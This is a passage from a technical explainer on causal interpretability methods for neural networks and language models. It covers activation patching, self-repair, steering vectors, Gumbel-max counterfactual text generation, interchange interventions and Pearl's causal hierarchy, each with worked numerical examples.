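If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris" in the third run, the component carries information that matters for the answer. Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring this with logits, the scores that a language model converts into probabilities. Let LD be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The patching effect is then

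(LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

If the logit difference (LD) is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 0 in the patched run, the effect is 4/8 = 0.5, so the patch restores half of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs. One reason to prefer this measure to the probability of "Paris" is that the probability can miss components that work against the right answer, because they can't lower it much further when it is already close to 0.

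Their main finding is that the conclusion can depend on how the prompt is corrupted. An influential earlier method added random noise to the model's representation of the subject, here the Eiffel Tower, instead of naming a different landmark. Zhang and Nanda tried both methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts with GPT-2 XL, restoring five adjacent MLP layers at a time. MLP layers sit between the attention layers and process each position in the text separately. With noise, the effects had a clear peak around layer 16, which seemed to show where the model recalls facts. Across several versions of the experiment, this peak was two to five times as high as when the prompt named a different subject.

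Adding noise and swapping in a similar word also picked out different attention heads in GPT-2 small on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the model should answer "Mary". One head in the first layer normally helps by detecting that "John" appears twice, but with noise it seemed to make the model worse. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into a state its training did not prepare it for, and they recommend the swap instead. They describe their evidence as tentative, and on some arithmetic tasks in another model the swap produced the sharper peaks.

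The direction of copying also matters. In the two-node network, let X be 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Copying A's clean value into the corrupted run changes the output from 0 to 1, so A alone is enough to restore it. Copying A's corrupted value into the clean run leaves the output at 1, because B is still 1. A researcher who ran only one of these experiments would therefore call A important or irrelevant depending on which one they ran.

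### Total, direct and indirect effects

B shows how a second component can hide the effect of the first. *The Hydra Effect* uses three definitions from the causal literature to separate a component's own contribution from the reactions of later components. Suppose we change Z from its ordinary value z to z′ on input u. Let M be all the variables between Z and the output, m their ordinary values, and m′ their values after Z changes.

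- Total effect: Y(u | do(Z=z′)) − Y(u)
- Direct effect: Y(u | do(Z=z′, M=m)) − Y(u)
- Indirect effect: Y(u | do(Z=z, M=m′)) − Y(u)

An ordinary ablation of Z measures the total effect, because later components can change in response. We measure the direct effect by ablating Z while holding the later components at their ordinary values. We measure the indirect effect by keeping Z at its ordinary value and setting the later components to the values they would take if Z were ablated. We can average each of these effects over P_U.

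The paper illustrates them with a network whose output is y = x + f, where x copies the input u. In the self-repairing version, f is 0 as long as x equals u, and becomes u if x takes any other value. In the erasing version, f is always −x. With u = 1 and x forced to 0, the effects are:

| Version | Ordinary output | Total effect | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-repair | 1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
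| Erasure | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 |

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here because the output is a simple sum. They don't add up this way in networks in general. An ablation would give 0 in both versions, even though x is the source of the output in the first and has no influence on it in the second.

### When other components compensate

In a transformer, each layer adds a list of numbers to a running total called the residual stream, and the model computes its logits from the final total. We can therefore estimate a layer's direct effect on a logit from what it adds, without ablating the layer. We might expect the total effect of ablating it to be at least as large, because ablation also disrupts later layers that depend on it.

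*The Hydra Effect* tested this on Chinchilla 7B with 1,209 factual prompts, ablating layers by replacing their activations with those from 15 other prompts. For most layers and prompts, ablation changed the logit of the model's preferred word by less than the layer's contribution. When a middle layer was ablated, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the loss, so removing a layer that contributes 1.0 would lower the logit by only about 0.3.

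This recovery has two causes. A later attention layer sometimes contributes more, as the first section described, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the preferred word's logit, lower it less when the word has less support. The share due to each varies. After ablations at layer 23 of the model's 32 layers, almost all of the recovery came from the MLP layers, so it would be wrong to say that another component had taken over the missing one's job.

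Some researchers had attributed self-repair to dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. But self-repair also occurs in Chinchilla 7B, which was trained without dropout, so there must be another cause.

More recently, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that adjacent layers partly cancel each other even when nobody intervenes. They compared what the layers add using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the average similarity between adjacent layers was about −0.2. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

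To check that the second layer was reacting to the first, they multiplied the first layer's addition by factors between 0 and 2 before the second layer read it. The larger the addition, the more strongly the second layer opposed it. When they removed the addition, the second layer tended to add something in the missing direction, most clearly in the early layers. They caution that this last reaction might come from a separate self-repair mechanism. The pattern was absent from GPT-2, where earlier work had found backup heads, so it can't explain all compensation.

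Patrawala and colleagues also estimated how a layer responds to small changes in its input. If the layer responds to a change Δ by adding λΔ, the running total ends up with (1 + λ)Δ. For the strongest directions in what the previous layer added, λ was often close to −1, which cancels the change, or close to 0.5, which makes it 1.5 times as large.

This could make steering harder, because a change along a direction with λ near −1 would mostly disappear one layer later. Patrawala and colleagues suggest this may explain why earlier researchers had to amplify features to as much as ten times their highest normal value. In their experiments, the correction began to weaken once they more than doubled what a layer added. They did not test the link with steering or their proposal to steer along directions that the next layer does not correct.

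A small total effect is poor evidence that a component does little in ordinary runs, because the rest of the network can compensate when the component is removed. But an engineer who plans to delete the component needs the total effect, since the same compensation will occur after deployment.

Reporting the direct effect alongside the total effect reveals some of the compensation. Ablating several components together can also help. In the two-node network, setting A or B alone to zero has no effect, but setting both to zero lowers the average output from 0.3 to 0. However, thirty components have over a billion possible combinations, so researchers need some prior idea of which components back each other up.

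### Activations that the network never produces by itself

Even a replacement value taken from a real run can put a network in a state it never reaches on its own. In the two-node network, A is often 0 and B is often 1, but they are always equal unless someone intervenes. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose a network's activations are pairs of numbers that always fall within a circle of radius r around the origin. Taking the first number from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, about 1.41r from the origin.

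They also built a small network to show how this can mislead. It takes four activations and passes them to three units, each of which outputs 0 if its sum is negative:

- Unit 1: 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
- Unit 2: h₂ − 0.5
- Unit 3: h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

The network labels an input positive if the units add up to more than 0. Two natural cases are positive and two are negative. A common way to turn negatives into positives is to add the difference between the two groups' average activations, which here is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

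| Case | Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Positive 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Negative 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative 1, shifted | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Negative 2, shifted | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

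The shift makes both negatives positive, but the first changes label because of unit 3, which is never active in a natural case. The experiment correctly predicts the effect of adding this vector, but taking the vector to be the direction the network uses would misrepresent how it normally recognises positives.

The same shift can have side effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third label and a context signal to the network. Their weights imply that, without the shift, the first negative would get the third label only when the signal exceeds 1.25. After the shift, it gets that label whenever the signal is above 0.75, so a test that used only weaker signals would miss the side effect.

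Grant and colleagues credit Makelov and colleagues (2023) with showing earlier that patching can combine a direction that has no effect on behaviour with a dormant one, which could affect behaviour but doesn't vary between inputs. A minimal example, not from either paper, has two activations. The first is 1 or −1 depending on the input and doesn't affect the output. The second is always 0, and the network outputs it. Suppose a researcher copies the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) from a run with activations (1, 0) into a run with activations (−1, 0). The result is (0, 1), so the output changes from 0 to 1. The diagonal seems to carry the input's value to the output, although without patching the output is 0 for every input.

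Interventions often shift activations away from their natural distribution. Grant and colleagues examined three methods in language models: adding a difference between average activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and copying values along a learned set of directions from another run. All three produced activations whose distribution differed measurably from the natural one.

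Results from these methods can still be correct. Suppose the next layer multiplies its input by weights W. If the activation is h + v, where v is the unnatural part and Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so v doesn't change the layer's result. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a departure from natural activations is harmful depends on the claim. An engineer who will steer a deployed model with a vector wants to know everything that vector does, including its effects through units that are normally inactive. Those same effects are a problem for a researcher who wants to know how the model works without steering.

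One remedy is to move the altered activations back to the nearest mixture of natural ones. In the small network, this moves both shifted negatives to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the network no longer labels either one positive. Grant and colleagues take this as confirmation that the unnatural activations caused the effect. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a mixture of natural activations can also be unnatural. The network never produces (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and would label it negative even though it is the average of the two positive cases.

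The usual search for directions to patch rewards those that produce the expected output when copied between runs. Grant and colleagues' main proposal is to add a penalty for moving the patched activations far from the average of natural activations that have the intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to the natural ones without making the patches less accurate.

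In a simulated task with ten classes, using the penalty alone reduced the distance from the natural distribution from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The resulting directions also worked better on classes that the search had not used. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that hidden units may still switch on even when activations are closer to natural ones. They also have no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones, and they showed the improvement on new classes only in simulations.

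### Whether steering works on new inputs

Steering replaces an activation h with h + αv, where v is a chosen direction and α sets the strength. The average effect can hide large differences between inputs. If steering raises the log odds of the desired answer by 2 on 70% of prompts and lowers them by 1 on the other 30%, the average effect is +1.1.

Research on real models has found this kind of variation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) summarises a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues, which found that the reliability of steering depended heavily on the behaviour and the dataset, and that some behaviours could not be steered at all. On individual prompts, steering often had little effect or even the opposite of the intended effect. It also worked less well when the prompts differed from those used to compute the vector.

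Braun investigated why some behaviours are easier to steer than others, using Llama 2-7B-Chat, which is now several generations old, and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each behaviour, the method pairs an answer that shows the behaviour with one that doesn't, subtracts their activations and averages the differences to get the vector v.

Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions. For example, the differences (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) average to (1, 0), and so do (1, 3) and (1, −3). Both pairs give the same steering vector v, but its cosine similarity with each difference is about 0.995 in the first pair and only 0.32 in the second, where v describes neither example well. Steering was also more reliable when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along v. Braun concludes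 that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

An engineer can use these measurements to identify a vector that is likely to work badly before steering with it, but not to fix it. Braun tried seven ways of wording the training prompts. The resulting vectors had clearly different directions but worked about equally well, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one wording tended to be hard to steer with the others.

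*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that different vectors can have similar effects. It compared outputs under a steering vector with outputs under the same vector plus a perpendicular component, using the original prompts and prompts with new topics or genres. The differences between averages were mostly small relative to the standard deviation, though they reached about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness on the original prompts. The two vectors' effects stayed similar on the new prompts, but this doesn't show that steering still worked there, since both vectors could have lost their effect.

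Control therefore requires generalisation as much as prediction does. The bound from the previous section applies, with the effect on each input in place of the surrogate's error. If every effect lies between −M and M, moving from input distribution P to Q changes the average effect by at most 2M × TV(P, Q).

Suppose steering raises the log odds of refusal by 1 on direct requests for harmful information, and lowers them by 1 when the request is part of a story. If 80% of the test prompts are direct, the average effect is 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6. If only 30% of users' requests are direct, the average effect is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and steering makes the model less safe. Half of the probability has moved from direct requests to stories, so the bound is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the change in the average effect. Measuring the effect separately for each type of request would have shown that steering lowers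 refusal on stories, as long as the test included both types.

An intervention experiment supports a claim only about the average effect of changing a specific component, with a specific replacement or strength, on a specific outcome for inputs like those tested. According to Joshi and colleagues, ablating a circuit can support the claim that doing so changes behaviour on the evaluated prompts, but not that the circuit is the only part of the model responsible. We also can't infer from the average what the change would have done in one particular run, unless we repeat that run with the change in place.

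## Asking what would have happened in a single case

The simplest way to answer a counterfactual query is to repeat the run with a change. Pearl's procedure of abduction, action and prediction also covers cases where we can't repeat the run exactly because we don't know everything that went into it.

Suppose 50% of a model's prompts are ordinary questions, 30% are direct requests for harmful information, and 20% hide such a request in a story. The model answers the ordinary questions and refuses the rest. When we ablate one attention head, the model also answers the direct requests but still refuses the stories, so the answer to the interventional query "How often would the model refuse without this head?" is 20%. Now suppose a log shows that the model refused in one run, but somebody has deleted the prompt. Would the model still have refused in that run without the head?

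1. **Infer the unobserved input.** Only the two harmful kinds of prompt lead to a refusal. The prompt was a direct request with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and a story with probability 0.4.
2. **Intervene.** We ablate the head and leave everything else alone.
3. **Recompute.** Without the head, the model refuses only the stories, so the counterfactual probability of a refusal is 0.4.

If the log had kept the prompt, the first step would have left only one possibility, and a single altered run would have given a definite yes or no. The same is true of any network without randomness if we know its whole input.

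### Why sampled text is different

A language model usually picks each token at random, using the probabilities it has computed. If we alter the model and run it again, the new text may differ because of the alteration or because of new random numbers. To isolate the effect of the alteration, we have to treat the random numbers as part of the input and keep them fixed.

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, do this with a standard method called the Gumbel-max trick. The sampler adds a separate random number G_t to the log probability of each token t and picks the token with the highest total:

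token = argmax_t [ log p_t + G_t ]

Each G_t comes from a Gumbel distribution, for which P(G ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x)). With this noise, the sampler picks each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. The noise is the only source of randomness, so the prompt and the noise together determine the text.

Suppose the model gives token a probability 0.6 and token b probability 0.4, and it samples a. An intervention would have swapped the two probabilities, so the interventional probability of b is 0.6. For the counterfactual, let L = G_b − G_a, where G_a and G_b are independent Gumbel variables. L has a logistic distribution, so P(L < x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

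- The original model picks a if log 0.6 + G_a > log 0.4 + G_b, which means L < log 1.5.
- The altered model picks b if log 0.6 + G_b > log 0.4 + G_a, which means L > −log 1.5.

The formula gives P(L < log 1.5) = 0.6 and P(L < −log 1.5) = 0.4. Both conditions therefore hold with probability 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and

P(b after the swap | a before it) = 0.2 / 0.6 = 1/3.

With fresh noise the answer would be 0.6, because the two draws would be independent. If the original model had picked b, the altered model would certainly also pick b, since any L above log 1.5 is also above −log 1.5. Averaging over the original model's two possible picks gives 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.6, which is the interventional answer.

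The figure of 1/3 depends on how the sampler works. Another sampler might list the tokens from most to least probable, draw a number R uniformly between 0 and 1, and pick the first token if R is below that token's probability. Before the swap, it picks a when R < 0.6, but the swap moves b to the top of the list, so the same values of R then give b. Every run that produced a would have produced b, and vice versa.

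| Sampler and noise | Chance of b if the model had picked a | Chance of b if the model had picked b | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max, same noise | 1/3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Sorted list, same R | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Either, fresh noise | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The two samplers have equal averages, so we couldn't distinguish them by running the original and altered models with fresh noise, however many times we did it. No sampler with these probabilities could give an answer below 1/3. The model picks a before the swap with probability 0.6 and b after it with probability 0.6. These add up to 1.2, so both must happen together with probability at least 0.2, which is 1/3 of 0.6. In this example, Gumbel-max changes the token as rarely as possible.

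A related property, counterfactual stability, is the main argument for Gumbel-max. Roughly, the token should change only to one whose probability has risen by a larger factor than the original token's. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, give the example of an intervention that raises *a* from 0.6 to 0.7 and lowers *b* from 0.4 to 0.3. A stable sampler that picked *a* before the intervention would pick it again. The sorted list is not stable, because in the swap it replaces *b* with *a* even though *b* has become more likely.

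Gumbel-max isn't the only stable sampler. Ravfogel and colleagues also use a model of human choice from 1927, in which each option's score is a fixed value plus independent noise from a shared distribution. They show that under this model, only Gumbel noise gives the right probabilities when there are more than two tokens. Chatzi and colleagues note a later argument that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application. These arguments matter when nobody knows how a text came about. If we know which sampler the software used, that sampler determines the counterfactual, whether or not it is stable.

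### Replaying the noise in language models

Chatzi and colleagues record the noise by storing the state of the random number generator at every token, and their sampler returns to those states when it regenerates the text. Restarting from the same seed would not be enough, because the edited run begins partway through the text and the random numbers would go to the wrong tokens. Because the noise is recorded, the first step of the counterfactual involves no guessing, and the answer is one text instead of a probability.

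In one example, Llama 3 8B-Instruct wrote a story about a Captain Lyra who finds a golden island and loses everything she loves. Researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. With fresh sampling noise, the story diverged from the original after a few words. With the original noise, it matched for longer, but then Maeve wished for her lost love to return and the story ended happily. Since the noise was the same, the name change must have caused the new ending.

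They then replaced one token in each of the model's answers to 2,000 prompts, once in the first half of the answer and once in the second, and measured how many edits separated the regenerated text from the original. The regenerated text was closer to the original when they reused the noise than when they drew fresh noise, for both Llama and Ministral-8B-Instruct. This was still true when the sampler considered only the most likely tokens, a common practice that can break counterfactual stability.

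Chatzi and colleagues also used the method to look for bias. They had Llama generate census records and kept 114 fictional people. When they changed each person's sex and replayed the noise, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose. Comparing median incomes might have missed this, because the median was the same for men and women. An average effect might have revealed it, but replaying the noise also shows whose income changed.

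When the noise behind a text wasn't recorded, Ravfogel and colleagues sample noise that could have produced it. At each position, they draw a total (score plus noise) for the chosen token, then draw totals for all the other tokens from distributions cut off below that value. They subtract each token's original score from its total to get the noise, which they then use to generate text from the altered model. The unaltered model would reproduce the original text exactly with this noise, so every difference comes from the alteration. Another draw of the noise could give a different counterfactual text.

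One study tested several ways of altering GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b, including steering, further training to follow instructions, and MEMIT, a method for editing facts in a model's weights. For each altered model, it generated 500 continuations of openings from Wikipedia sentences, most of which had nothing to do with the alteration. A perfectly targeted change would have left the unrelated texts unchanged. MEMIT came closest, with a normalised edit distance of 10–15%. Instruction training changed the subject of one text from an Egyptian weightlifter to a squash player. These distances can exaggerate how much an alteration changes the model's preferences, because one different token changes the context for all the tokens after it.

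One MEMIT edit was meant to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome. Of the counterfactual versions of 75 texts that originally mentioned the Louvre and Paris, about 55% placed the museum in Rome and 45% still placed it in Paris. Other details also changed. In one text, the Louvre's founder changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian, and the founding year from 1308 to 1108. Comparing each original with its counterfactual shows which texts the edit failed to change and what else it changed, which an average success rate does not show.

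*Gumbel Machine* (2026) generates alternative versions of students' writing and uses recovered noise to adjust how closely the new text resembles a reference.

### Swapping one step between two runs

Huang and colleagues used interchange interventions, which copy part of one run's activations into another, to locate the steps of an algorithm. These interventions test a hypothesis made up of a simple algorithm and an alignment map, which specifies where the network stores each of the algorithm's variables.

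For example, suppose we think a network adds three numbers by computing S = x + y and then S + z, and that a certain part of one layer stores S. The test has three runs:

1. Run the network on a base input, such as (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
2. Run it on a source input, such as (4, 5, 6), and save the part that supposedly stores S. According to the algorithm, S is now 9.
3. Run it on the base input again with the saved part copied in. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12.

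Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such pairs for which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that this is 1 minus the risk of an interpretability task, where μ gives every interchange intervention the same probability and D counts a wrong prediction as 1. It criticizes researchers for typically reporting the accuracy without a measure of uncertainty, although they estimate it from a limited sample. For example, with 90 matches in 100 randomly chosen pairs, the standard error is 0.03.

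The third run answers a counterfactual query about the base run, because it keeps the same input and changes one thing. But the accuracy is an average over many pairs, so Joshi and colleagues don't count it as counterfactual evidence. We can't tell from an accuracy of 0.9 whether the hypothesis holds for one particular input, though we might be able to tell from that input's own interchange runs.

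The alignment map can cause more serious problems. Most researchers use linear maps, which find each variable along fixed directions in the activations, but the test's definition also allows maps that do complicated computations of their own. A small example, not taken from any of these papers, shows the danger. A network receives two bits, p and q. Its hidden layer stores both unchanged, and its output is 1 if they differ. Suppose we wrongly hypothesize that the hidden layer already stores M, which is 1 if the bits match, and that the output is 1 − M.

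A flexible map can translate (p, q) into (M, p) and back, because M and p together determine q. Suppose the base input is (0, 0), where M = 1, and the source input is (0, 1), where M = 0. Copying the source's M into the base run gives M = 0 and p = 0, which translates back to p = 0 and q = 1. The network then outputs 1, as the hypothesis predicts. The output matches the prediction for every pair of base and source inputs, so the accuracy is 100%, even though the map compares the two bits and the hidden layer never does.

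In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that, under assumptions they describe as reasonable, an unrestricted alignment map can match any neural network to any algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites their work as showing that these methods can produce explanations even for random networks. A random network has learned nothing about the task, so if it scores highly, the algorithm must come from the map.

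Requiring a linear map prevents much of this, but it assumes that networks store features linearly. Sutter and colleagues argue that without this assumption there is no principled way to balance the map's complexity against its accuracy. The randomised-network test from the section on description could help. Fitting an equally flexible map to randomised versions of the network would show how accurate the map can be without any learned computation. Beating that baseline wouldn't show that the explanation is unique, because an incompatible algorithm could score just as well.

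### Can anyone check a counterfactual?

Joshi and colleagues write that counterfactual claims "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says interpretability is in a better position than other sciences, because "the system is fully accessible" and researchers can make any intervention. The two papers are mostly discussing different claims, though their statements couldn't both be true of the same ones.

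Joshi and colleagues include claims about activations. Using the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts from the previous section, they ask what the model would have written in the Eiffel Tower run if layer 5 had had its values from the Colosseum run. They say ordinary activation patching performs only the second of Pearl's three steps. The first step would require inferring what else, besides the recorded activations, led the model to "Paris", and the third would require holding that fixed.

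In a network without randomness, the prompt and weights determine every activation, so nothing else has to be inferred. Copying in the Colosseum values and running the remaining layers completes the third step. Joshi and colleagues say it is an open problem when patching coincides with a true counterfactual. For claims about activations, patching does so whenever the altered run keeps the same prompt and sampling noise, so calling these claims "largely unverifiable" is too strong.

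They have a stronger case when they ask researchers to specify what stays fixed. In the self-repairing network from the previous section, forcing x to 0 leaves the output at 1 if the later component can react, but lowers it to 0 if we hold that component at its ordinary value. We can check both results, but the answer to "Was x necessary for the output in this run?" depends on whether we hold the later component fixed. In practice, somebody investigating a harmful answer from a commercial chatbot may also have neither the model's weights nor the random numbers used to generate the answer.

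Claims about concepts are harder to verify, even with full access. Suppose we ask whether a model would have refused a request if it hadn't recognised the request as harmful. Before we can intervene, we have to decide which activations "recognised as harmful" refers to.

Suppose a model refused a prompt, and we want to know whether it would still have refused if it hadn't detected harm. Let h₁ and h₂ be two activations that are both 1 for every harmful prompt we have tested and 0 for every harmless one. The model refuses whenever h₁ is 1, and h₂ has no effect on its output. Setting h₁ to 0 on the refused prompt makes the model comply, while setting h₂ to 0 changes nothing. Both results are certain, but they give opposite answers to our question. The fact that h₁ controls the refusal doesn't show that it represents harm. It could instead detect violent words, which happened to appear in all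 the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones. In that case, setting h₁ to 0 shows what the model would have done if it hadn't detected violent words, and h₂ might be what represents harm.

To find out what h₁ represents, we need prompts that contain violent words without harm, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, or harm without violent words, such as a politely worded request for a poison recipe. More interventions on the same prompts won't be enough. Choosing prompts this way is roughly what Joshi and colleagues mean by controlled supervision. They describe an autoencoder that learns concepts from pairs of texts that differ in some of those concepts. If sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the autoencoder can't separate the two.

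*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is closer to this view than its remark about access suggests. It argues that the most common interpretability tasks are not identifiable, even though researchers can record and alter everything, and that full access makes it easier to find out which queries would single out one explanation. Neither paper gives a reason to doubt an exact rerun with one activation changed. Both are concerned with what people conclude about concepts from such a rerun, and Sutter and colleagues show that it settles little if we are free to choose any map between concepts and activations.

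### A different application or a different life

Counterfactuals about a network's inputs can be just as easy to check and to misread. Suppose a bank's network approves a loan if the applicant's annual income exceeds their expenses by at least $20,000. It rejects an applicant with an income of $50,000 and expenses of $35,000, because the margin is only $15,000. One more run, with an income of $55,000 and the same expenses, gives a margin of $20,000, so the network would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned that much.

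The applicant may take this as advice to earn $5,000 more. But as in Strobel and colleagues' loan example, a change in income can also change expenses, so advice requires a causal model of the applicant's life and all three of Pearl's steps. Suppose that in this model

expenses = 0.4 × income + personal costs.

1. **Infer.** The applicant's personal costs are $35,000 − 0.4 × $50,000 = $15,000.
2. **Intervene.** We set income to $55,000.
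3. **Recompute.** Expenses rise to 0.4 × $55,000 + $15,000 = $37,000. The margin is $18,000, and the network still rejects the application.

Each extra dollar of income adds only 60 cents to the margin, so the applicant would need to earn about $8,300 more, not $5,000. An answer based on the average applicant would also be wrong. If personal costs average $10,000, the average applicant with an income of $55,000 has expenses of $32,000 and gets the loan. The first step matters because this applicant's personal costs are higher than average.

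Chatzi and colleagues draw a similar distinction in their census experiment. In one version, they changed a fictional person's sex and kept every other attribute listed before income. In another, they let the language model rewrite the attributes between sex and income, such as occupation. The effects on income varied more in the second version. They could measure both because the model writes the intermediate attributes itself. These results describe how the model associates attributes, which may not match how sex affects income in real life.

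The bank can check what its network would have done with a different form by running the network on that form. Nobody can rerun the applicant's year with a higher income, so the advice depends on the assumed figure of 0.4 and on personal costs staying the same. The advice also concerns a future application, and the bank may have changed its network by then. A bank that tells rejected applicants "you would have been approved with an income of $55,000" should therefore add that this assumes everything else on the form stays the same.

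## When an answer found for one purpose holds for another

Researchers often reuse an explanation for a purpose they did not test it for. A team might train a probe to detect a concept and then steer along the probe's direction, or find where a model recalls a fact and then edit the weights there. Whether this works depends on how the new queries relate to the ones the explanation was tested on. For the rungs of Pearl's ladder, part of the answer follows from simple mathematics.

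### What agreement on one rung implies about the others

Peyrard and West measure how far apart two causal models are on each rung. They start from a distance D between probability distributions, such as total variation.

- **Observational distance (OD):** D between the two models' observational distributions.
- **Interventional distance (ID):** we pick a variable at random, force it to a random value in both models, and measure D between the results. ID is the average over these choices, and "no intervention" counts as one of them.
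- **Counterfactual distance (CD):** we update both models on the same piece of evidence and measure ID. CD is the average over possible evidence, and "no evidence" counts as one option.

For models with n variables, where every option is equally likely, they show that

OD ≤ (n + 1) × ID and ID ≤ (n + 1) × CD.

This holds because there are n + 1 options for the intervention, one for each variable plus "no intervention". ID is therefore the average of OD and n other distances. None of these is negative, so ID is at least OD/(n + 1). By the same argument, two models that agree on every counterfactual query must also agree on every interventional and observational one.

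The reverse is false, as the first section showed with a variant of the two-node network in which B copies A instead of X. Undisturbed, the two networks behave identically, so OD = 0. If we force A to 0, B is still 1 in 30% of the original network's runs but never in the variant, which gives a distance of 0.3. If we force A to 1, B is 0 in 70% of the original's runs and never in the variant, which gives 0.7. The average for A is 0.5. Interventions on B or Y have the same results in both networks, so with three variables

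ID = (0 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.125.

The two samplers in the previous section show the same thing for interventional and counterfactual queries. Every interventional query about the swapped probabilities has the same answer for both samplers, but the counterfactual probability is 1/3 for one and 1 for the other.

The inequalities are less helpful when two models agree only approximately. In a network with a million activations, an ID of 0.001 shows only that OD is below about 1,000, and total variation can't exceed 1 anyway. Giving the undisturbed run more weight helps. If a query has probability w in μ, a surrogate's risk is at least w times its error on that query, so

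error on the query ≤ risk / w.

If undisturbed runs carry half the weight, a risk of 0.01 means the error on those runs is at most 0.02. If researchers test a surrogate almost entirely on interventions, it could have a low risk and still describe the network's ordinary behaviour badly.

In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) show that the reverse direction normally fails, because data from one rung almost never settle questions on a higher rung without further assumptions. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that almost every causal model has a counterpart that agrees with it on all queries up to one rung and disagrees on the next. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so a model picked at random has probability zero of being one.

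The answers differ widely in one of their examples, where doctors in an imaginary population decide who gets a drug. The survival rate is 43 percentage points higher among treated patients than among untreated patients. But if everybody took the drug, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. This happens because the drug is harmful on average, but the doctors are good at choosing whom to give it to. The counterfactual answers show this. Of the untreated patients who died, only about 2% would have lived with the drug, and of the untreated patients who survived, about 89% would have died with it.

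The ladder doesn't constrain someone who has the full network (see the first section). The theorem is also about causal models in general, so it can't prove that a particular trained network has such a counterpart, although the variant does for the two-node network.

No rung covers inputs outside the input distribution. Suppose that in one network A and B are 1 whenever X is at least 1, while in another they are 1 only when X is exactly 1. If X is always 0 or 1, the two networks agree on every observational, interventional and counterfactual query, so all three distances are 0. But when X is 2, the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. An engineer who tested a surrogate with every possible intervention, but only on inputs of 0 and 1, would not detect this difference.

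### Which circuit explains the two-node network?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the two-node network to show how the choice of queries determines which candidate explanations remain. The candidates are four circuits: {A}, {B}, {A, B} and the empty circuit. As in the second section, nodes outside the circuit stay at 0, and the error is the share of inputs on which the outputs differ.

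**Three candidates match the undisturbed output.** We have already seen that {A} reproduces the output. {B} does too, for the same reason, and {A, B} is the whole network, so all three have an error of 0. The empty circuit always outputs 0, which is wrong when X is 1, so its error is 0.3.

**Preferring the smallest circuit leaves two candidates, {A} and {B}, with one node each.** Swapping the names A and B leaves every rule of the network unchanged, so any criterion that treats the two nodes alike must give both circuits the same score. Worse, this preference eliminates {A, B}, the only candidate that contains both pathways.

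Changing the input distribution doesn't reveal a difference between the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B}. All three give the right output when X is 0 and when X is 1, so their average error is 0 however often each input occurs. This result about average error isn't in the paper, but it follows directly from the correct outputs.

Interventions on single nodes leave one candidate circuit. When we force a node to a value, circuits that contain the node use that value, and circuits without it are unaffected. The table shows the errors when X is 1 with probability 0.3.

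| Query | Empty | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| do(A=0) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| do(A=1) | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| do(B=0) | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| do(B=1) | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

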